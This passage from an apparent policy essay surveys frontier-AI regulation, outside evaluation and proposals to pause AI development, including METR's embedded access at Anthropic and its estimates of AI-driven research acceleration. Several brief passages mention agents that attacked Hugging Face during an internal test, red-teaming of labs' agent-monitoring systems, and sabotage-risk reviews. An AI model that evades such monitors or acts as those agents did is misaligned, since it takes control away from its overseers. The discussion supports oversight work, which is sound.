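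That argument is persuasive about broad AI laws but weaker against SB 53, whose heaviest duties don't apply to small businesses. The industry's best-known figure, the CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about \$600 billion through 2035, also gives the argument little support. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), \$561 billion of that (94 percent) is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

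Entrenchment is a more serious concern. If the leading companies' current practices become the legal standard, regulators may keep treating them as sufficient long after better methods exist. Large companies can also afford audits more easily than a new rival that has just crossed the threshold. Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring regular reviews of the rules and by increasing duties gradually, as the tiers in the FRONTIER Act are meant to do.

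### The federal bills and the fate of state law

Whether state AI laws survive depends on preemption, the power of Congress to override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation. None of these three actions is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. The privacy group EPIC argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel state law on their own, and no court has yet settled how far the administration can go in overriding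 it.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft's rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification, and its three-year limit on state regulation. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call (2026) that the bill would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling".

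Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, made a similar complaint at the December debate. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to Keith. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about 200-fold in three years at the pace the AI Security Institute estimated in February. Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and let states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. This division is sensible in principle, but no federal statute currently covers the catastrophic risks.

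The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced the following month, would change that. Its duties rise with each tier:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A large developer would also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows it.
- A very large developer would keep a licensed outside verifier, with access to its records at any time.

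If a verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, including its development and its use inside the company. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could continue after that only if the Secretary again found a danger. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost \$10 million a day. That is about 7 percent of the daily revenue of a company that earns \$50 billion a year, so criminal charges for wilful violations might matter more.

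This would be much stronger than anything in American law today, but the standard verifiers would apply is looser than it sounds. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model brings \$200 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost \$10 trillion, then on a straightforward reading the model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent. That limit is twenty times the 0.1 percent that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk. The test would also permit a higher risk for a more valuable model.

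According to the summary, officials could also raise the bill's compute and revenue thresholds, which would exempt ordinary models as the field grows. The summary includes no power to lower the thresholds when developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute.

As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. States could still regulate the people who use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. In November Trahan changed course and proposed that the federal law override only weaker state laws. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. The new version would also require disclosures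 and audits when AI helps build its successors.

If a federal law overrides only weaker state laws, someone has to decide which laws are weaker. A state might require incident reports within 72 hours but no audits, while the federal law requires audits but allows more time for reports. A court could compare the laws duty by duty and keep the strictest version of each, or compare them as a whole, which would be harder to predict. The duty-by-duty approach protects people better, but it leaves companies with some of the patchwork they complain about.

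Anthropic has circulated its own bill. thezvi describes a leaked draft that was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and that would have overridden much state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that the company had pushed for a stronger SB 53 than the one California passed, and that in June he had publicly supported giving the government power to block releases.

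None of these bills is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to House committees in July and was still pending there, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Unless Congress passes it by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a bill that protects state laws will have a better chance. But they will have 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump could veto whatever passes. Binding American rules for frontier models will probably come from the states for some time yet.

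### Grading users as well as developers

Most of these laws regulate the company that builds a model. Separate proposals would regulate who may use it, since the same cyber tool is much less dangerous when a hospital's security team uses it than when a criminal does. Companies already restrict access themselves, as Anthropic did with Mythos and OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber tools. In June, Anthropic added another 150 organisations to its trusted partners for Mythos, according to Fortune (2026).

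Toh and Jain want regulators or independent bodies to run such a system, so that developers no longer decide alone who gets access. They would judge each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Each of these scales points to one of their three tiers, and the system goes into the highest tier that any of them indicates:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}},\, T_{\text{autonomy}},\, T_{\text{field}},\, T_{\text{use}})$$

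A maker therefore can't avoid the strict tier by labelling a powerful model "educational". Within a tier, a system gets the widest access allowed if there is strong evidence that it is safe. If its safeguards are easy to remove, it gets the narrowest access or moves up a tier until its maker supplies better evidence.

Taking the highest score is cautious, but it may restrict too many systems. Toh and Jain rate autonomy from 0, where a system only answers questions, to 4, where it can acquire resources or create further agents. At level 3, a system works for long periods with authority to act outside the conversation, which they think should push it towards the strictest tier. Software engineers already use coding agents that fit this description. If regulators allowed only vetted organisations to use them, many people whose work endangers nobody would lose an everyday tool. A narrower rule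 could restrict particular abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in other people's software, and leave the rest of the model available.

Under Executive Order 14409, officials and developers are to choose early users, called "trusted partners", together, and agencies are to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Liu points out that the order contains no public criteria for a trusted partner, so a rejected organisation can't tell what it lacks. She wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Otherwise the tools may go mainly to large, well-connected companies, while the hospitals and utilities that need the most help wait.

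A longer list of partners also gives attackers more ways in. If each of 150 organisations had a 1 percent chance a year of letting an intruder use its account, the chance of at least one such breach in a year would be $1 - 0.99^{150}$, or 78 percent. Providers can reduce the damage by recording use and cutting off compromised accounts. But open models soon catch up in cyber ability, so restrictions on users only give defenders more time.

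### China's approach

China's rules depend more on whether an AI service is offered to the public than on the size of the model behind it. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer these services to people in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, whatever the developer spent on training. Under official technical guidance from 2024, providers should prepare at least 500 questions that a model ought to refuse, and show that it refuses at least 95 percent of them.

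This is stricter than American law in that officials can keep a service off the market. But the assessments deal largely with a model's output, including political content, and a high refusal rate doesn't show whether the model could help with a cyberattack if somebody removed its safeguards. The 2023 measures also exempt research and internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so a rule with this exemption would not have applied to them.

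Chinese experts have shown growing interest in scrutiny based on capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no compute threshold, because what counts as frontier changes with technical progress and with a system's tools and permissions. Where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends something close to an if-then commitment, which includes testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance and keeping the ability to shut the system down. Contributors included people from Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and European groups such as SaferAI. The report does not represent any government's position.

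The paper also assessed how prepared 24 countries were to deal with frontier AI. Most did better on institutions than on testing and verification. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

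## How close must outside reviewers get?

Most of what the public knows about frontier models comes from the companies that build them. Those companies run more tests than anyone else, but they profit when the results look good. They now use some of their most capable models for months before outsiders can try them, so a reviewer who waits for the public version may be studying a model that the company has already surpassed.

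### What developers miss in their own work

A company can be candid and still fail to notice its own faults. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in a classifier (software that screens for dangerous use) for eleven months. It also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi), Zvi Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

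Outsiders have found such faults with fairly little effort. In March one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, did the same at OpenAI in three weeks, with a similar result.

Outsiders can also judge whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about AI that automates research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed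 up research before it could do all of it.

A weak argument can still have a true conclusion, so METR's review did not show that the risk was high. But Anthropic's staff had presumably read the argument many times before publishing it.

### Four depths of access

Reviewers can work at several distances from a company, and the distance determines which problems they can find.

| Depth | What reviewers can examine | What they can find | What they may miss |
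|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | The product that any customer can use | Harmful abilities and weak safeguards in that product | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards conceal |
| Testing before release | A model that the company is about to launch | Dangerous abilities, while the company can still delay | Trouble during training and internal use, and anything that takes longer to find than the test lasts |
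| Internal evidence | Unpublished results, data and drafts | Weak arguments and missing evidence | Facts that the company leaves out |
| Work inside the company | Internal systems, documents and staff | Differences between policy and practice | Excluded subjects, deliberate concealment, and whatever a small team has no time to read |

Anyone can do the first kind of review and publish the results without the developer's permission. But public models give a poor picture of the frontier. Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The argument fails once the internal models are included.

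Testing before release lets the developer act on what reviewers find. Its value depends on which version reviewers get and how long they have it. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* recounts that when METR examined GPT-4, it said a reliable judgment would require the final version and a chance to do its own fine-tuning, or further training.

Time is often the tighter limit. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, agreed to test GPT-6 Astra for five business days before release but got only four and had to narrow its assessment, according to *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, an NPR report carried by KPBS. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice of a release.

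The rule from the section on evidence shows roughly how testing time limits what reviewers can conclude. If a team runs 100 independent trials a day and sees no failures, it can rule out failure rates above about 0.75 percent after four days and above about 0.15 percent after twenty. More time also lets testers try better tools and follow up on strange results, which may matter more than the number of trials.

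Even a long test before release comes too late for some dangers. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, as the attack on Hugging Face later showed.

In the third kind of review, the company gives reviewers access to its internal files. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of a report arguing that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of a series. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that, for the later review of the February risk report, METR could draw on some of Anthropic's non-public evidence that it had seen in other joint work. The February report relied on internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey.

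A reviewer who reads a file can ask about something missing from it only if there is some sign that the thing exists. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with access close to that of its own staff, is more likely to hear about what the file omits. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an embedded evaluator at OpenAI might have connected the early signs that the company's staff failed to connect. Nobody can be sure, since the staff had the same opportunity.

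The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing, sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence they justify. The levels run from AAL-1, a time-limited audit of particular systems, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

An evaluator who works in the company's offices but has to accept every document as genuine may see a great deal and still offer little protection against a dishonest company. In its 2025 review, METR took many of Anthropic's answers on trust. That seems reasonable for a voluntary pilot, but unverified answers would be a weak basis for deciding whether a company may continue training a very dangerous model.

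### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch.

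Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing the removed information. METR said its report would describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

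These terms followed a dispute. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication.

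Anthropic doesn't pay METR for the work. METR's *Featured Research* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (free use of their models). METR is funded by donations, and in August it reported raising about \$71 million in commitments over the previous six months.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards.

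Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to regulators placing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, thinks this comparison works against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the reading. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

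A small team can still be useful if it knows where to look. Suppose a company has five serious unreported problems and the evaluators have time to examine a random tenth of its activity. Their chance of finding at least one is $1 - 0.9^5$, or 41 percent. Examining 30 percent would raise it to 83 percent. Both figures are too high if the company steers the team towards its better-run projects. A tip from an employee could help more than a larger sample, which is why private interviews matter.

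Krell's suggested test is whether Anthropic adds embedded staff as its models become more capable. Doing so would apply graded scrutiny to the number of reviewers, but Anthropic hasn't promised it.

### How fast was Anthropic speeding up?

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. The first estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speedup came from using AI to do AI research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, before and after the October announcement. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the project as separate from the embedded evaluators, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Associated Press report.

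The evidence was unusually broad. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, records of improvements in training methods, internal surveys and documents about research AI had done by itself. It also held about 15 interviews with important staff, on topics agreed in advance that left out the most sensitive matters. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the unreleased models were new, with training runs that ended between July and October. Anthropic declined a few of METR's data requests.

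METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI created. The index combines scores from many tests into one number, so that researchers can compare models even when an older test has become too easy. METR compared two rates of growth:

$$s = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before October 2025}}$$

It found $s = 1.9$, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the index had been rising by 10 points a year, it would now be rising by about 19, though the data would be compatible with anything from 15 to 28. So in one year, Anthropic had made about two years of progress at the old rate.

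The published documentation for Haiku 5.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had given a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. An outsider without access to those models could not have made the same estimate.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval because METR allowed for the index itself being misleading. Scores on tests that a computer can grade may rise faster than performance on messy real work. The old rate may also have been unusually low. In the example above, if the normal pace was 13 points a year rather than 10, the speed-up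 would be only about 1.5 times. The reporters Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that there were also disagreements within METR's team.

Finding the cause was harder than measuring the change. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from using AI. If a fraction $f$ of the extra speed comes from AI, the pace without AI would be

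$$1 + (1-f)(s-1)$$

times the old pace. With $s = 2$ and $f = 0.8$, that gives 1.2, so on this simple reading Anthropic would still have sped up by a fifth without AI's help. METR thought other causes had played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025.

In informal polls on Slack, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. The two figures can be compatible. If AI makes half of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes

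$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/12} \approx 1.8$$

times as fast. People would then spend most of their time on the half that AI can't speed up.

So far AI mostly assists human researchers. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no convincing evidence that shortages of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. Its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and it was not confident in its conclusion.

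A doubling of pace at one company shows that AI can speed up AI research considerably, but not that the speed-up will keep growing, as an intelligence explosion would require. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts fully automated research less than a year away, but METR's published evidence can't support a date that exact.

The result is more convincing because many of the people involved had expected a smaller one. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a large speed-up, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

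### Low risk and a threshold that may have been crossed

METR's second report reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had rated this risk "low", but with less confidence than before because its best tests for it had become too easy. METR read the public report, a private version and other unpublished data. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted by the Associated Press.

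Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already, based on her own reading of the policy and her colleagues' findings. Before the November reports, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR had also questioned the methods of one of Anthropic's risk reports while affirming that the risk was low.

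A company can cross such a threshold while the risk is still low, because the threshold concerns the speed of research and the rating concerns the chance of a catastrophe. Fast research leads to disaster only if it also produces a dangerous system and the safeguards fail. Suppose automated research has a 2 percent chance of getting out of control this year, and a 5 percent chance of then causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 0.1 percent. If faster research doubles the first chance, the total becomes 0.2 percent. Many people would call both figures low, but the second is twice the limit that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of acceptable risk.

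The August report also covered an earlier period, the six months to July, while METR's estimate described October, after Anthropic had trained more models. At twice the old pace of progress, a rating goes out of date twice as quickly, so a company that reviews its risks every six months would have to do so every three to keep the same amount of progress between reviews. Embedded evaluators could help because they don't have to wait for the next report.

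An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low and the company has time to prepare. It's useful only if somebody acts on it, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause unilaterally.

### What the redactions leave out

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of that project, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions freely, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

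Readers can therefore see the 1.9-fold estimate and the general reasoning behind it. They can't check most of the evidence about what caused the acceleration, or the analysis of possible bottlenecks, though both matter for predicting what happens next. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. Even the people who saw all the evidence were unsure how to interpret it, so a second team might have reached a different conclusion from it.

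McCandlish, who is also the officer responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what drove the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and worsen the risks that worried METR by showing other developers how to go faster.

His second reason is serious. If a company discovers that a certain way of using AI doubles the pace of research, publishing the method could double it elsewhere. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it also had commercial reasons for secrecy, and an outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular deletion.

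A government body or a second evaluator, bound to secrecy, could read the full report and say whether it agreed with METR. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the report, by subpoena if necessary. The October arrangement should also help, because it narrows the categories of information Anthropic can redact, but how much it helps will depend on whether those categories include evidence about the causes of acceleration.

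McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of its progress, including where the company stood relative to its policy. No such report seems to have appeared by early December, so Anthropic has apparently not yet responded publicly in detail to Cotra's reading of the threshold.

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November study from Harvard's Belfer Center by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, covers 449 evaluations of frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The evaluations contained 1,120 distinct findings, and the researchers classified 211 of them as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under the companies' own frameworks.

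Of the 211 findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those, or 86 percent, Casper and his co-authors found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. Governments did little more. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of all the findings, and only one case involved binding action.

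The definition is strict, so the result doesn't show that companies ignored 86 percent of the warnings. A developer might fix a fault without announcing it, perhaps to avoid telling attackers what it had changed. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the true response rate would be about 57 percent instead of 14 percent. Some responses are also public. For example, METR published its recommendations on OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, together with OpenAI's follow-up.

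The silence is a problem even if companies made many of the repairs. An evaluator who reports a weakness and hears nothing has to repeat the test to learn whether the weakness still exists. Customers and regulators can't tell which companies repair their models. The study compares AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concludes that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up would make companies more consistent.

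A modest version would require few resources. The developer would have to respond to each serious finding by a deadline, describing its repair or explaining why it had made none. If the details could help an attacker, the developer could give them privately to the evaluator, who would say publicly whether the repair worked. Deeper access makes repairs easier to check, because an embedded evaluator doesn't have to wait for a new release.

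### Independence, expertise and secrecy

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Suppose three evaluators would catch a certain flaw 90, 60 and 30 percent of the time. The chance of detection would be 60 percent if somebody else assigned one of them at random, but 30 percent if the company picked the most lenient. This could happen even if the company didn't intend to hide anything, since it may prefer people who are pleasant to work with.

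Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such laws would let an evaluator refuse a four-day test without losing the chance to test at all. The White House Accord is voluntary, so it imposes no such legal requirement.

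Anthropic says its evaluators must be independent of the developer and must not, for example, own its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Its partnership with Accenture is hard to reconcile with the spirit of that rule. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate Anthropic's models, but Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote its products to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

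METR has no such contract, but it has disclosed subtler ties. It says working with unreleased models and receiving free computing give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and people involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with company employees. METR recently adopted a policy meant to balance the skills it needs against possible bias.

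METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It told Anthropic in May that a risk report did not support its conclusion, and in November that another understated the pace of acceleration. METR received more access after the first criticism. However, readers can't tell from published reports whether an evaluator softened its wording or decided not to ask for something, and Anthropic could still choose not to continue the arrangement.

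Stricter rules on independence would shrink a field that is already small. Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who worked on nuclear safety before turning to AI, points out that people with enough expertise have probably met the people they assess. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a frontier company might leave only reviewers who couldn't recognise a misleading result. It seems more practical to ban financial interests, require disclosure of personal ones, and have more than one organisation examine the most important claims.

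Government institutes and universities could supply some of those second opinions. They have less to lose than a small nonprofit if a company stops cooperating, though they also need access to unreleased models.

Closer access also creates a security risk, because every organisation that learns a developer's secrets is another place somebody could steal them from. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's own machines, as six METR employees do at Anthropic, but then the developer can see much of what the evaluators are looking at.

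## Why hold AI back until people can enhance their own minds?

Better access helps only if reviewers can understand what they see. METR's staff read Anthropic's evidence in full and were still unsure what had caused the company's speed-up. Some people expect this difficulty to grow until no human can judge the most capable systems. They conclude that AI development should stop until people have raised their own cognitive ability by biological or technical means, which is called human intelligence amplification.

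### Three versions of the argument

The case for waiting needs four premises:

1. Making a superintelligence safe is beyond present human ability.
2. People can't hand the problem to AI, because they would have to understand its solution well enough to check it.
3. AI's abilities are growing much faster than people's, so the gap will widen.
4. People could become much more capable and remain trustworthy.

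Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to defending all four. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website of their book, they compare today's AI researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to making gold and couldn't tell real knowledge from illusion. A few scientists do better, such as Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, decades before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting an idea to work when it won't. Ordinary science can manage without such people because researchers learn from their failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a first failure with a superintelligence would leave no chance to try again.

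A calculation shows why the quality of judgement matters so much. Suppose one in ten proposed methods for making superintelligence safe really works. Reviewers approve 90 percent of the sound methods and a fraction $f$ of the unsound ones. The chance that an approved method works is

$$P = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9f}$$

If reviewers approve 80 percent of the unsound methods, $P$ is 11 percent, so people learn almost nothing from their approval. If they approve 5 percent, $P$ rises to 67 percent. To reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.1 percent, they could approve no more than about one in 10,000 unsound methods.

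Under this reasoning, graded scrutiny leads to a halt in development. If nobody can tell good evidence of safety from bad, no amount of evidence can justify letting a developer continue, and adding reviewers doesn't help if they all lack the same crucial idea.

The second premise is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer often takes much less ability than finding it. A simple computer program can check a formal proof that few people could have written. Some researchers hope to use such proofs to provide guarantees, such as that a person can always shut a system down. But somebody has to decide what to prove, and nobody knows how to state mathematically that a system will be safe in the real world. The premise is therefore more convincing for the problem as a whole than for some of its parts.

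In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, argues instead that a more intelligent population would reduce the risk of extinction from AI, partly because people would have less reason to build dangerous systems. For example, if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, fewer people would want to risk building such systems to do it. The essay defends enhancement and does not propose a plan for restricting AI.

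Jed McCaleb (2023), a technology entrepreneur, argues in *We have to Upgrade* that human-level AI is inevitable and that people will lose control soon after it arrives. Even if AI obeyed people, awful people would use it to do awful things. He concludes that people must become superintelligent and wiser too, perhaps by connecting their brains to computers. He describes a race between this upgrade and the loss of control, and guesses that the upgrade will come about nine years too late. He doesn't propose a ban, and he welcomes AI that could help with the science behind the upgrade.

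Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced people would lose a race against AI. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they compare such people to cyborg horses built with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. One of McCaleb's readers expected enhanced people to keep up for a few weeks or months at most, so any benefit would have to come from better decisions early on. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to halt AI first, which would give enhanced researchers years or decades to work out how to build a safe superintelligence.

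### What would be restricted?

People who want to hold AI back disagree about what to stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, supports allowing tool AI, meaning AI built for bounded tasks under human direction. He would ban highly capable systems that are both general and autonomous unless their makers could guarantee control. Vishal Kapoor, a researcher and strategist, wants to ration the tools people already use, according to The Next Web's *AI doesn’t need to replace humans to weaken human capability* (2026).

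| | Ban on superintelligence | Limits on autonomous general systems | Limits on today's tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended by | Scher and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares | Aguirre | Kapoor |
| What stops | New training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and research that leads towards superintelligence | Any system above $10^{27}$ FLOP of training or $10^{20}$ FLOP a second in use | Some uses of AI, especially in education and original research |
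| What continues under supervision | New training between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP | Systems below those limits, with stricter rules for more general, autonomous and capable ones | Not specified |
| What stays free | Use of existing AI, and small new models | Weak or narrow systems | Most everyday use |

The treaty is strict enough to stop anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1 or gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, though people could keep using both. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and that gpt-oss-120B took about $5 \times 10^{24}$.

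Aguirre's limit on training is 1,000 times higher, and below it he would scale scrutiny according to whether a system is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers would have to register a system strong in two of these before training it, and submit to independent audits before releasing it. For a system strong in all three, they would need government approval of a safety plan before training, and then a safety case that guarantees a low level of risk. When Aguirre wrote the essay in early 2025, few systems could do long tasks alone. Today's coding agents are arguably strong in all three, so his rules would now restrict products that many people use at work.

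Aguirre does not make human enhancement a condition for lifting the limits. He even lists human bioengineering among the things he thinks societies were right to restrict. Scher and colleagues would end their ban when people can build superintelligence safely, whatever makes that possible. Yudkowsky and Soares call enhancement the most promising of several paths, and they are happy to work with people who would ban both enhancement and superintelligence.

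No prominent writer seems to defend the strictest position, that people should give up today's AI tools until they can enhance their own minds. The best argument for it is that today's AI products fund future models and help build them. Anthropic's figures on the share of its research already done by AI support the claim that they help build them. But a limit on training new models would address the danger more directly and let people keep the tools they have.

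### Would smarter people make AI safer, or build it sooner?

Benson-Tilsen begins with the reversal test from philosophy. Anyone who thinks more intelligence would increase the danger should ask whether less intelligence would reduce it. If it wouldn't, today's level would have to be the best one, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

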